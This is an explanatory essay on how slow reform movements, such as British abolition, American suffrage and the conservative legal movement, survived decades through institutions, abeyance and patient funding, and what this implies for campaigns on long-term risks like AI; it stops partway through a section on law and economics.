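# Slow reform and long-term risk: how institution-building and sustained advocacy are meant to work

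## What slow reform is, and why it is applied to long-term risks

Slow reform is the pursuit of a change in law or public belief over decades. A slow reform movement is an organised effort to do this, and it usually outlasts its founders' working lives. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes were slow reform movements. The Fabian Society was another, a small group of British middle-class socialists who from 1884 pressed for much of what became the welfare state. An example from the opposite side of politics is the network of economists who argued for freer markets for decades after the Second World War.

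People who worry about catastrophic risks from new technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), study the Fabians and the free-market economists because both movements began with few members. Most of their contemporaries thought their views eccentric. On the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander treated the two groups as mirror images and suggested that would-be intellectual movements should study them as generals study Napoleon. It is harder to say whether their methods suit a danger that falls mainly on people who do not yet exist.

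### Terms

A **theory of change** is a stated chain of causes from what a group does now to the outcome it wants, with the assumptions at each step. Planners usually write one backwards, starting from the goal and asking what would have to be true just before it. Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* contains a small example. Engineers find a robust way to watermark AI-generated content, legislators make the watermark compulsory, and AI regulation has an early victory to build on. This assumes that the watermark survives editing, that legislators want it, and that a small win leads to larger ones instead of reducing the pressure for more regulation. The essay's author rejects that last worry, citing the record of the climate movement.

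**Institution-building** means creating organisations, professions, university centres or public bodies that carry on a purpose after their founders are gone. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, two leading Fabians, helped found the London School of Economics in 1895, which still trains officials and researchers.

**Sustained advocacy** is advocacy that people keep up for years, through elections and defeats. *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) defines advocacy broadly, as concerted efforts to steer public policy, and sometimes private decisions, towards socially useful ends. This includes research, activist journalism and coalition-building as well as lobbying. American suffragists, for example, had a constitutional amendment introduced in Congress in 1878 and were still pressing for it when Congress passed it in 1919.

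A **long-term risk** is a possible large harm, often unprecedented, whose main victims are in the future or cannot yet be identified. An engineered pandemic is an example, because nobody can say today who would die in it.

**Counterfactual impact** is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. In 1887 the Fabians demanded votes for all adults, and by 1928 British women had the vote on the same terms as men. But Henry Hunt had raised women's suffrage in Parliament in 1832, and John Stuart Mill did so again in the 1860s. The Fabians' counterfactual impact is only the part of the change, or of its speed, that would not have happened without them, and that is hard to measure. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt describe causal chains in politics as foggy, and they think it is better to evaluate a whole organisation or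 field than a single project.

### The chain from an idea to an enforced law

Slow strategies differ in style, but most of them rely on the same sequence.

1. An idea gains committed people. They must be willing to work for years without a win, and some of them must be able to write, organise and raise money. Numbers matter less: the Fabians never had more than several thousand members.
2. Those people build organisations. An organisation has to find a steady income and replace its founders without losing its aim.
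3. The organisations prepare proposals. A proposal must be specific enough for an official to adopt and cheap enough for the public to accept, which sometimes means waiting for engineers. Solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times what they cost when the Second Thoughts essay appeared, and no government of the 1970s could have ordered a general switch to clean power.
4. An opening comes, such as a crisis or a change of government (political scientists call it a policy window). The movement rarely controls the date, so the proposal and the people who understand it must still be there when it arrives.
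5. A law passes. Its supporters need a majority on the day, and support broad enough that the next government leaves the law alone.
6. A public body enforces the law. It needs skilled staff, a budget, legal powers and some protection from the firms it regulates.

Slow reform can fail at any of its six steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70 per cent chance of success once the one before it has succeeded. All six then succeed about 12 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent a step, they succeed about 53 per cent of the time. Real movements do better than these figures suggest because they can repeat a failed step, for example by reintroducing a defeated bill, and this is much of the case for patience.

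The steps also need not follow a strict order. Second Thoughts cites the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. Many of the law's specific policies were fairly recent, but the organisations that helped develop them were often much older and had spent years earning the trust of politicians and their staff. The essay concludes that people worried about AI can build organisations before they agree on an agenda. A commenter on an effective altruism forum, in *Maybe this process generalises*, described a more orderly process in which someone identifies a problem and others move on to tactics, policy development, advocacy and implementation. The commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had by then gone through every stage, and asked for examples from climate change or nuclear weapons.

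### Why ordinary politics neglects long-term risks

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill write that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and that official estimates of what a law will cost seldom reach beyond a decade. They sort the causes of this short-sightedness into three kinds. The first is limited knowledge. The effects of a policy in forty years are uncertain, so even a well-meaning minister gives them less weight. The second is motive, since people favour themselves, their friends and the present. The third is institutional. Elections reward visible benefits that come soon, and no government can firmly bind its successors, so voters have reason to distrust a promise of benefits in thirty years.

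The absence of the victims underlies all three. Future generations have essentially no political representation, and history gives little reason for optimism about groups in that position. *What Helped the Voiceless?*, Mauricio's set of case studies for the Effective Altruism Forum, examines how excluded groups gained legal protection or the vote, mainly through the abolition of slavery and the extension of the franchise to poorer citizens. Goodwill played a part, but these groups mostly won because they could make their exclusion harmful to those in power or their inclusion useful. Britain abolished its slave trade two to three years after rebels in Haiti forced Napoleon's army out, and emancipated its slaves one to two years after a huge rebellion in Jamaica. Rulers in Central and Eastern Europe ended serfdom because they thought it weakened their armies. Future generations lack this kind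 of leverage because they cannot rebel or serve in an army.

The closeness of those dates does not prove that the revolts caused the laws, and Mauricio, who is not a professional historian, built the explanation from the same cases that support it. One of the cases also counts against it. Laws against cruelty to children passed very quickly once organisations began to ask for them, though children had no power at all. Those laws placed little burden on powerful people (child labour, where money was at stake, was a separate matter). If that reading is right, concern for the powerless can be enough when protecting them requires little sacrifice, and the prospects of a measure against long-term risk depend heavily on how large a burden it imposes and on whom. A reader suggested to Mauricio that advocates could get round the absence of the victims by appealing to the long-term interests of people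 now alive, which overlap a good deal with those of their descendants.

People alive today may also struggle to organise politically if they do not know they will be victims. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text on political analysis, defines a politically organised group as one that understands its interests and can turn them into a programme, act together, and reward or punish politicians. It contrasts the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, with "future victims of gun violence", who do not yet know who they are. About 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks at gun shows, but Congress voted the proposal down several times.

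The same text adapts a scheme by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. Wilson used the term entrepreneurial politics for cases where opponents are organised and beneficiaries are not. Most measures against long-term risk start in this position. A safety rule for a dangerous technology gives everyone a little protection, but firms that already employ lobbyists bear its cost this year. A 2006 directory of Washington representatives listed 13,776 organised interests, of which about 52 per cent were corporations, trade associations or professional bodies and 4 per cent were public interest groups.

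The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups stay unorganised because each member gains from a campaign whether or not they pay for it, so few pay. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* gives the example of a dispute over public money for a football stadium, in which the opponents could raise only $20,000. As Wilson's word "entrepreneurial" suggests, someone may still find it worthwhile to organise such a group, and then both sides have a lobby. Slow reform movements for long-term risk are largely attempts to create such a lobby on behalf of people who cannot join it.

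Politicians get little credit even for measures that succeed. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties between 1988 and 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but, on average, not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Among the possible reasons they give are that nobody can observe how bad a flood would have been without the levee, and that the benefit may arrive after the politician has left office.

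*The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the extreme case, in which the more people believe a warning, the less credit the person who gave it receives, because the disaster never comes. Its example is a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggerated scare. One reason the harm did not arrive was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that cut the gases responsible.

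Foresight is still possible in a democracy. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief based on research from 2022, reports that legislators underrate public support for preparedness. This may be compatible with Healy and Malhotra's finding, since many voters in the counties they studied had probably never heard of the preparedness money, and a politician who advertised it might fare better. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, a survey of more than 1,500 elected politicians, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas note that, in theory, elections should make politicians short-sighted, but that direct evidence is surprisingly lacking. MacKenzie (2013) disputes the general claim that democracies cannot deal with long-term problems. Jacobs's *Governing for the long term*, a study of pension policy in four countries, describes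 obstacles that some policies overcome: electoral risk, the difficulty of prediction, and interest groups that would rather take a larger share now than accept a long-term bargain.

### How long the historical cases took

The table gives a starting point and a decisive result for each of the main cases.

| Case | Start | Decisive result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery, British Empire | 1787, London abolition committee | 1833, Slavery Abolition Act | 46 |
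| Women's suffrage, United States | 1848, Seneca Falls convention | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 72 |
| Women's suffrage, Britain | 1866, mass petition to Parliament | 1928, equal voting rights | 62 |
| British welfare state | 1884, Fabian Society | 1948, National Health Service | 64 |
| Turn to free markets, Britain | 1947, Mont Pelerin Society (free-market thinkers) | 1979, election of Margaret Thatcher | 32 |
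| Conservative legal movement, United States | 1982, Federalist Society (conservative lawyers) | 2022, end of the constitutional right to abortion | 40 |
| International control of atomic energy | 1945, atomic scientists' campaign | 1946, failure of the American plan at the United Nations | 1 |
| Protection of the ozone layer | 1974, first scientific warning about the gases | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
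| Climate change | 1979, first World Climate Conference | 2015, Paris Agreement (a partial win) | 36 |

The counts depend on the choice of dates. If the British abolitionists' decisive win was the end of the slave trade in 1807, they took 20 years rather than 46. By the dates used here, the six campaigns over rights, welfare, markets and law took 32 to 72 years. The ozone campaign was much faster, helped by the fact that the danger included skin cancer in people already alive. Campaigners on other risks may lack that advantage. The list also leaves out the many forgotten movements, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of success.

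These durations are the central difficulty in applying the methods to AI, because some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning systems with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a few years. Slow reform works partly by waiting for openings, and a movement with less time will see fewer of them. If an opening has a 5 per cent chance of coming in any given year, a group that can wait thirty years has about a 79 per cent chance of seeing at least one, compared with about 23 per cent for a group that has five years.

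Second Thoughts, which argues for a long-term approach to AI, concedes that AI will probably move faster than climate change, possibly much faster. Safety work would then have to speed up too, or regulation would have to slow AI down. The essay's case for patience also depends on a 2023 judgement that the really serious risks lie in the medium and long term, and that society already knows more or less how to handle the disruptions of the next few years. If that judgement is wrong, campaigners will have to rely mostly on existing organisations, because new ones will not have time to mature.

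## How campaigns survive decades without winning

A movement that needs forty or seventy years to succeed spends most of that time losing. It has few allies in government, and much of the public considers the question settled. Sociologists call such a period **abeyance**, when a movement cannot win or grow but keeps its people, aims and skills together. Ephraim Mizruchi used the word in 1983 for the ways societies keep marginal and dissident people occupied to preserve order. In a 1989 paper, the American sociologist Verta Taylor asked instead how an organisation preserves dissent. She studied the American women's movement, which most accounts described as ending with the vote in 1920 and starting again in the 1960s.

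### The National Woman's Party after 1945

Taylor found the missing link in the National Woman's Party, once the militant wing of the suffrage campaign. After 1920 its leader, Alice Paul, wrote an Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution, and the party spent the next half-century lobbying for it. The political scientist Jo Freeman describes the party as concentrated in Washington and reliant more on legacies and rich donors than on a large membership.

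The party needed such backers because feminism had become disreputable by the late 1940s. A popular 1947 book, *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex*, called feminists severe neurotics. The party's membership fell from 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign to about 4,000 in 1945 and 1,400 in 1952. Its list of active members fell from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, or about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, roughly eight would have remained in 1966, when feminists founded the National Organization for Women. The decline had probably slowed, since four of the ten people who signed the new organisation's statement of purpose belonged to the party.

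Taylor also credits party members with a crucial part in President Kennedy's Commission on the Status of Women in 1961 and in the ban on sex discrimination in employment in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It is hard to judge how much difference they made. Some of the commission's sponsors wanted it as an alternative to the Equal Rights Amendment, and historians still argue over the motives of the segregationist congressman who proposed the ban.

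Taylor's account, as summarised in Kaftan's *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (2020), is that an organisation sustaining a movement through a lull keeps activists in touch with one another, maintains a stock of goals and tactics, and gives members an identity with a sense of mission.

### Five features and their costs

Taylor named five features that help a group survive without winning. In *Abeyance structure*, an entry in a French dictionary of social movements, Johsua (2009) explains how each one works.

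One way campaigns survive is by keeping a few people for decades, which serves a movement better than having a larger group whose constant turnover would destabilise it. But *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements* proposes that each cohort of activists keeps the collective identity it formed on joining, and that movements change partly through the arrival of new cohorts. If so, a group that keeps the same members for thirty years also keeps their original understanding of the problem.

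Commitment matters because membership becomes less rewarding as success becomes less likely. People who are strongly attached to a group's beliefs, goals and tactics are less likely to leave and put their energy into something else. In the National Woman's Party, this attachment left members isolated. Attachment to tactics can also hurt a group, since a method that worked on one Congress may fail with the next.

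Exclusiveness means shrinking to a small, homogeneous vanguard, which is enough to keep the organisation alive. The National Woman's Party did this partly by choice. One member called it an "elect body" with a single point of agreement, and the national leaders refused to let state branches recruit more widely. Disputes over this in 1947 and 1953 drove out some of its remaining members.

Centralisation provides stability, coordination and technical skill, so some work continues even in the worst years. The party's critics also saw drawbacks, and a letter that circulated in 1947 accused Paul of treating her own circle as an elite and everyone else as commonfolk.

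The last feature is a shared culture, which gives meaning to the lives of people who reject the established order and have achieved little. The party had its Washington headquarters, Belmont House, and members who remembered going to prison for picketing the White House. Those memories drew in very few younger feminists in the 1950s, though they later made Paul a symbol for them.

Johsua's own example, the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, suggests a less demanding method. This French far-left party grew quickly after the protests of May 1968 and lost most of its base in the 1980s. Its premises and printing press kept it working, and friendship kept members from leaving. Many members also worked in trade unions and in associations for the unemployed and the badly housed, so they had fresh contacts and recent practice when protest revived in 1995. Johsua suggests that these outside bodies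 were holding structures too. Activists who work in them keep their skills without having to persuade every colleague of the whole programme.

Later scholars have found gaps in Taylor's account. Kaftan reports that Paul Bagguley, who studied British feminism after 1990, thought the theory focused too narrowly on formal organisations. Loose networks carry a movement through bad years less efficiently, and he warned that they may go beyond abeyance and disappear. Holland and Cable studied a local campaigning group in Knoxville, Tennessee, which went through two cycles of decline and revival. Its ability to mobilise depended more on its internal organisation than on outside politics.

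Another objection is that turning inwards can itself cause defeats. *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, a research outline from the Australian National University, cites work by Sawyers and Meyer on the American women's movement, which suggests that different strategic choices could have produced successful mobilisations. Similarly, Australian feminists won posts and policy units inside government unusually early, but those gains did not last once there was no longer a visible movement outside it. A group in abeyance therefore has to keep enough public presence to defend what it has already won.

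### Antislavery from Germantown to emancipation

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery. They argued from the Golden Rule, and added that people who thought theft unlawful should not buy stolen goods. Quakers governed themselves through local monthly meetings, regional quarterly meetings and a yearly meeting above both. According to Mueller's *Protest, 1688*, the monthly meeting sent the protest to the quarterly meeting, which found it "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine". The yearly meeting declined to give a judgement because the question affected so many other places.

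The protest then vanished until 1844, so it can't have had much direct influence, but other Quakers kept raising the subject. In 1696 the yearly meeting in Philadelphia advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves, but did not prohibit it. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* counts at least fifteen British and American statements against slavery by 1750, nearly all by Quakers.

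The meetings helped these objectors by being permanent. Someone who lost the argument one year could make it again the next, to people who shared the same scripture and expected to keep meeting for life. But the meetings could also expel members. Benjamin Lay came to worship dressed as a soldier and stabbed a hollowed-out Bible containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed the people near him. The Quakers disowned him. John Woolman made a similar case more gently and remained a member. It is now impossible to tell whether Lay's outrage helped or hindered Woolman.

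The Quakers changed their rules on slavery in stages. Bryn Mawr College's excerpts from the Quaker records present two publications of 1754, an official epistle and Woolman's essay on slaveholding, as the turning point. In 1758 the Philadelphia meeting urged members to free their slaves and appointed a committee to visit every family, of which there were thousands, and argue the matter in person. According to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758*, the meeting had no slaveholders left after twenty years. In 1774 Pennsylvania's Quakers barred members from buying or selling slaves, and in 1776, 88 years after the Germantown protest, they made freeing slaves a condition of membership.

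By then the Quakers had a settled position against slavery to pass on to outsiders, a network of meetings on both sides of the Atlantic, and writers used to explaining their views. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, record that 1,500 copies of a pamphlet by the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet had appeared in England by 1768, and that every available Member of Parliament received one. Almost nobody in Britain was then campaigning publicly against slavery.

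The committee that met in London in May 1787 had twelve members, nine of them Quakers. Quakers were a small, rather distrusted sect and could not sit in Parliament, so the campaign relied heavily on non-Quakers. Granville Sharp, an Anglican clerk, had spent two decades fighting court cases for enslaved people in England. Thomas Clarkson, another Anglican, travelled the country collecting evidence and finding local supporters, and William Wilberforce put the case in the House of Commons. The Quaker meetings supplied correspondents in towns where the committee knew nobody else. The committee decided to attack only the slave trade and leave slavery itself for later.

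Its chief instrument was the mass petition. The figures below are historians' usual estimates, and the early totals are rough.

| Year | Object of the petitions | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1783 | End of the slave trade (Quakers only) | 1 | 273 |
| 1788 | End of the slave trade | About 100 | 60,000 or more |
| 1792 | End of the slave trade | 519 | About 390,000 |
| 1814 | Preventing France from resuming its trade | About 800 | About 750,000 |
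| 1833 | Emancipation | More than 5,000 | About 1.3 million |

In the 1788 petition campaign, Manchester alone supplied more than 10,000 names. By 1792 Scotland had joined in, and Recovered Histories' *Anti-Slavery Movement* gives totals of more than 300 petitions from England and 187 from Scotland. Supporters also boycotted sugar grown by slaves, though this boycott was much smaller than its fame suggests. Faunalytics' *What Can British Anti-Slavery Teach Us About Animal Advocacy?* puts its peak at 4 to 6 per cent of the population.

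After the petitions of 1792, the Commons voted for gradual abolition of the slave trade, but the Lords postponed it. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, popular campaigning began to look like sedition, and the committee barely met between 1797 and 1804. When the political climate improved, the committee did not have to start again, because Wilberforce was still in Parliament and Clarkson's evidence still existed. In 1806 the abolitionists obtained a law against supplying slaves to foreign colonies, which they could present as a war measure. Parliament abolished the whole British trade in 1807.

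A second lull followed. Many abolitionists hoped that planters who could no longer buy replacements would treat their slaves better, and that slavery would gradually die out. They founded the African Institution to monitor enforcement. They could still mobilise supporters. When a peace treaty in 1814 allowed France to resume its slave trade for five years, three-quarters of a million people signed in protest. But nobody led a national campaign against slavery itself until 1823, when a new society formed in London to seek, in the words of its full title, only "mitigation and gradual abolition".

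Family ties kept the campaign going through this gap. Wilberforce handed the parliamentary leadership to Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had married into the Gurneys, a Quaker banking family. Buxton's brother-in-law Samuel Hoare was the son of a founding member of the 1787 committee. James Stephen, the lawyer behind the 1806 law, was Wilberforce's brother-in-law. Stephen's son, also named James, drafted the 1833 emancipation act as a government official.

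The younger campaigners also changed the demand to immediate abolition. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker convert, called for it in an 1824 pamphlet, and women's societies adopted the demand before the men in London did. From 1831 paid lecturers toured the country. Huzzey, a historian who traced the people behind Plymouth's antislavery petitions, shows that support there grew through an increasing variety of religious, political, cultural and economic institutions. A chapel or a trading association could take up the cause for a month and then return to its own business, so the campaign did not have to maintain a large organisation in every town.

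Events outside the movement's control also helped. Animal Charity Evaluators credits the failed uprising in Demerara, now part of Guyana, with eventually making British opinion more favourable to emancipation. A much larger revolt in Jamaica followed in 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 weakened the planters in Parliament. The act of 1833 paid slave owners £20 million and kept most of the people it freed in compulsory "apprenticeship" until 1838. Historians still dispute whether abolition would have come anyway. It is more certain that the organisers had people and methods ready each time an opportunity arose.

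### American women's suffrage, 1848 to 1920

About a hundred people signed the declaration at Seneca Falls in 1848. Only one of them, Charlotte Woodward, is known to have been alive when women won the national vote 72 years later. The American campaign therefore had to replace all its leaders, and it did so with less help from existing institutions than the abolitionists had from the Quakers.

The suffrage campaign also survived a twenty-year split. In 1869 suffragists divided over the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected the votes of black men but left women out. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it and founded one national association. Lucy Stone supported it and helped to found another, which put more of its effort into the states. The two associations competed for the same small pool of members until they reunited in 1890. Stone's daughter, Alice Stone Blackwell, did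 much of the negotiation. She had the advantage of belonging to a second generation, which had grown up with the quarrel but had not started it.

Anthony led the united association until 1900, when she handed it to Carrie Chapman Catt, who was 39 years younger. Four western states had given women the vote by 1896, but no other state did so until 1910. Yet by then suffragists had built organisations almost everywhere. McCammon (2001) found state associations in every state except Wyoming, where women already had the vote. Some were tiny, such as South Carolina's, which had at most 500 dues-paying members in the 1910s, while thousands joined in Massachusetts and New York.

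These associations trained the movement's campaigners. Catt later counted 56 referendum campaigns and 480 attempts to persuade state legislatures to hold one. Most failed, but in each one someone learned to canvass a district, raise money and count votes. In another study, summarised by The Communication Initiative, McCammon found that movements tend to adopt new tactics when members grow frustrated with ones that aren't working, rather than when they feel secure. New York fits this pattern. Suffragists lost a referendum there in 1915, reorganised, and won in 1917. Because New York had more seats in Congress than any other state, that victory also helped pass the federal amendment.

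Younger women also brought in ideas from abroad. Paul had gone to prison with the militant suffragettes in Britain before she founded the National Woman's Party. Catt's association disliked the party's pickets, and historians disagree about how much they helped. Having two organisations at least let the movement keep both kinds of activist, which neither organisation could have done alone.

Winning the vote then weakened the movement, which decades of defeat had not done. The main association became the League of Women Voters, which encouraged women to work within the parties and strongly opposed Paul's Equal Rights Amendment. Scholars disagree on whether hostile surroundings weaken a movement or rally it. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) examines this question through the two suffrage organisations' periodicals between 1910 and 1930. The decline was sharper in Turkey, where women won the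 national vote in 1934 and their main organisation dissolved itself the following year. Kaftan gives two explanations, official displeasure and the members' belief that they had achieved their goal. Turkey then had no effective women's organisation until about 1960.

### World federalists and Georgists

Two movements that also had devoted members, but did not win, make useful comparisons.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, many educated Americans concluded that only a world government could prevent atomic war. In 1947 several small groups merged to form the United World Federalists, which soon had more than 40,000 members. By 1949 over a hundred members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution to make world federation a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. After the Korean War began in 1950, cooperation with the Soviet Union became unthinkable and anti-communists treated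 internationalism as suspect. Several state legislatures withdrew their earlier support, and most of the United World Federalists' members left.

The world federalists had grown faster than the abolitionists of 1787 and had better access to power, but they lacked a first step that was worthwhile on its own. Ending the slave trade saved people from the slave ships whether or not slavery ended too, and a state suffrage law gave some women the vote. A partial world government offered no such benefit, and the plan needed Soviet consent. The federalists also relied on urgency, and people who join a campaign because they expect catastrophe within a few years have less reason to stay once those years pass. A small part of the movement survived by changing its aim, and decades later it ran the secretariat of the coalition that campaigned for the International Criminal Court.

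Henry George's followers were well organised. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George argued that the value of land comes from the community around it, and that a single tax on that value should fund the government. The book sold in enormous numbers, and George came second in the 1886 election for mayor of New York, ahead of Theodore Roosevelt. The British budget of 1909 included modest taxes on land values, which Parliament repealed in 1920. Pittsburgh taxed land more heavily than buildings from 1913 until 2001. Georgists also founded villages based on his principles, and set up an endowed foundation in 1925 and a school in 1932, both of which still exist.

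By Taylor's criteria this was a model of abeyance, but keeping the idea alive did not make it more acceptable, and its revival has been slight. One plausible reason is that the income tax gave governments the money they needed, which removed the fiscal problem George's tax would have solved. Another is that home ownership spread, so a tax aimed at large landlords came to threaten millions of voters, while the movement's supporters aged.

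A Georgist might answer that the movement is dormant rather than over. The National Woman's Party would have looked just as finished in 1952. The Australian project set out to develop criteria for judging whether a movement is flourishing, in abeyance or over, which shows how little agreement there was on telling a pause from an ending. Useful signs are whether anyone under forty is joining and whether outsiders have begun to use the movement's ideas.

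### How long organisations last, and how far they drift

Systematic evidence on survival is scarce. The best-known study, William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), sampled 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. About four in ten collapsed without winning either recognition or concessions. The sample predates modern professional advocacy groups, with their salaried staff and foundation grants, so the figure is only a rough guide to the odds today. Freeman explains that protest groups are fragile because they usually work in hostile surroundings and can ultimately rely only on the number, kind and commitment of their supporters.

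Even a modest yearly risk of closure adds up over decades. If a group has a 5 per cent chance of closing each year (an assumption for illustration), its chance of lasting forty years is about 13 per cent. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one survives is about 75 per cent, provided their risks are independent. Groups that share a funder, a host university or a scandal can close together, so the figure for a close-knit field would be lower.

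Nobody seems to have measured how campaigns' aims drift across a large sample. The cases suggest that drift has several causes. The suffrage association drifted after winning, and the world federalists after losing. The abolitionists changed their demand from gradual to immediate emancipation, and most historians count that as progress. Whether a movement has kept the original wording of its aim is therefore a poor test of drift. A better test is whether the people it set out to help would still recognise the work as theirs. Nobody can ask future generations, so organisations that work for them have to be judged against their own written purposes.

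AI safety groups are young by these standards, but they already provide examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, and within a few years turned to preventing the harm it might do. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which trained many of the field's early researchers, closed in 2024 after 19 years. The institute said the faculty that housed it had stopped it from hiring and raising funds. Its former members carried on elsewhere, much as the French activists did in their unions.

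Judging by these histories, such groups can protect themselves by spreading people across several host organisations, training successors while the founders are still at work, and pursuing smaller measures that would be worth having even if the larger programme failed. They should also be careful about recruiting members by predicting when transformative AI will arrive. If it takes longer than a few years, groups that staked their credibility on a short forecast may lose members as quickly as the world federalists did, even though the danger they warned of remains.

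## How long-term funding builds a movement

The National Woman's Party survived its worst decades partly on bequests and rich donors. Most campaigns have neither and depend on project grants, which usually run for a year or two and pay for a specific product, such as a report or a conference. **Patient funding** is money that a donor gives for many years, with few conditions, for results that are slow and hard to measure. The donor gives up a good deal of control and may never find out whether the money made a difference.

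### What patient funding buys

Long-term funding helps a movement mainly by letting people make careers in it. A young lawyer or scientist who takes up an unfashionable subject needs somebody to still be employing people to work on it in fifteen years. A university post offers that assurance, which a two-year grant does not, and its holder also teaches students, some of whom find posts of their own. Regular meetings help too, because people who have argued with each other for a decade know whom to call when a job opens up. General funding also lets an organisation drop a plan that isn't working, whereas one with a project grant usually has to deliver what it promised.

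**Field-building** means paying for the people, posts, meetings and journals that turn a concern into a recognised area of work. Luke Muehlhauser studied how funders had done this in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for his employer, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. He concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, such as fellowships, professorships and workshops, and that these often work. He picked his cases partly because good sources on them existed, so failed fields that nobody documented are probably missing.

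One of his cases is medical care for old people. In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation gave up its other interests to concentrate on it, and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. It paid for research centres, doctoral students and new courses. It also worked with its grantees to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams, which gave even medical schools without grants a reason to teach the subject.

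Donors also funded cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that would build objects atom by atom) for decades, yet both fields barely grew. The reason may be that their central claims are too doubtful. But Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both had sought public support before doing much technical work, and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out.

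### The conservative legal movement

The best-documented case of long-term funding is the campaign to move American law to the right. The political scientist Steven Teles told its history in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than fifty histories for his report. He thought Teles's book might be the most impressive, and he summarised it at length.

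By 1970 liberals were well established in the American legal profession. The New Deal had brought thousands of liberal lawyers into government, and many moved on to law schools and private firms. From the 1950s the Ford Foundation paid for legal aid and university fellowships. In 1963 the Supreme Court required states to provide a lawyer for defendants who could not afford one, which created more of the kind of jobs that attracted left-wing lawyers. Teles argues that this network protected liberal gains in the courts even after the voters who had supported them drifted away, so conservatives could win an election and still lose the court cases that followed.

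They first responded by setting up their own law firms. In 1973 lawyers leaving Ronald Reagan's administration in California founded the Pacific Legal Foundation with start-up money from a construction magnate, and business donors backed similar firms in other regions. According to the Claremont Review of Books, these firms resisted specialisation, stayed away from Washington and mostly wrote amicus briefs (arguments submitted in other people's cases) on matters that interested their patrons. The patrons were also unreliable allies, because a company that profited from a regulation wanted to keep it even if its owner favoured free markets.

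In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a conservative lawyer, wrote a scathing report on conservative public interest law firms for the Scaife Foundation. He argued that the movement had lost its consistency and moral standing by depending on business. He wanted it to organise by issue instead of by region, put most of its people near Washington, and compete with liberals in the universities. He thought young lawyers needed to see that a person could be caring and thoughtful and still reject left-wing views. He also objected to amicus briefs because they were easy to count but achieved little.

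The report circulated widely among conservative donors, and several foundations responded by withdrawing money from the work Horowitz had criticised. By the 1990s they had moved that money to newer groups, including two law firms, the Center for Individual Rights (1989) and the Institute for Justice (1991), which took important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* follows Teles in describing a transfer of power from the movement's business backers to people with intellectual motives.

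Teles says that none of the earlier firms came close to the newer ones' record in court. Decker, in *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change*, gives the Pacific Legal Foundation more credit. It began by defending the state government against liberal lawsuits, but within a year it was also suing public agencies on behalf of property owners. In 1987 it persuaded the Supreme Court that California's coastal regulator could not demand public access to private land in exchange for a building permit. The Reagan administration also hired several lawyers from the foundation and its sister firms. So at least one regional firm had corrected its strategy years before Horowitz wrote. But the foundation never turned ordinary Californians against the regulator, and in the 1990s a Republican governor signed a law giving the regulator more power.

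#### Law and economics

While the regional firms struggled, law and economics, another part of the movement, was doing well. It is the study of legal rules through their costs and the incentives they create. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, with some help from the Volker Fund, an early backer of free-market thinkers. Many of its practitioners were not conservatives, but its conclusions tended to favour markets over regulation.

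Henry Manne, a law professor who was good at raising money, did more than anyone to spread law and economics. He ran courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and later ran similar ones for federal judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. He also founded the first law-school centre for the subject, at Miami, and set up fellowships for economists who wanted a law degree. Sixteen of the 33 fellows found academic posts.

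The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the judges attended a seminar. After attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. This is unusually direct evidence that a funded programme changed what officials did. Attendance alone doesn't prove influence, since Ruth Bader Ginsburg went to a seminar and later became one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals.

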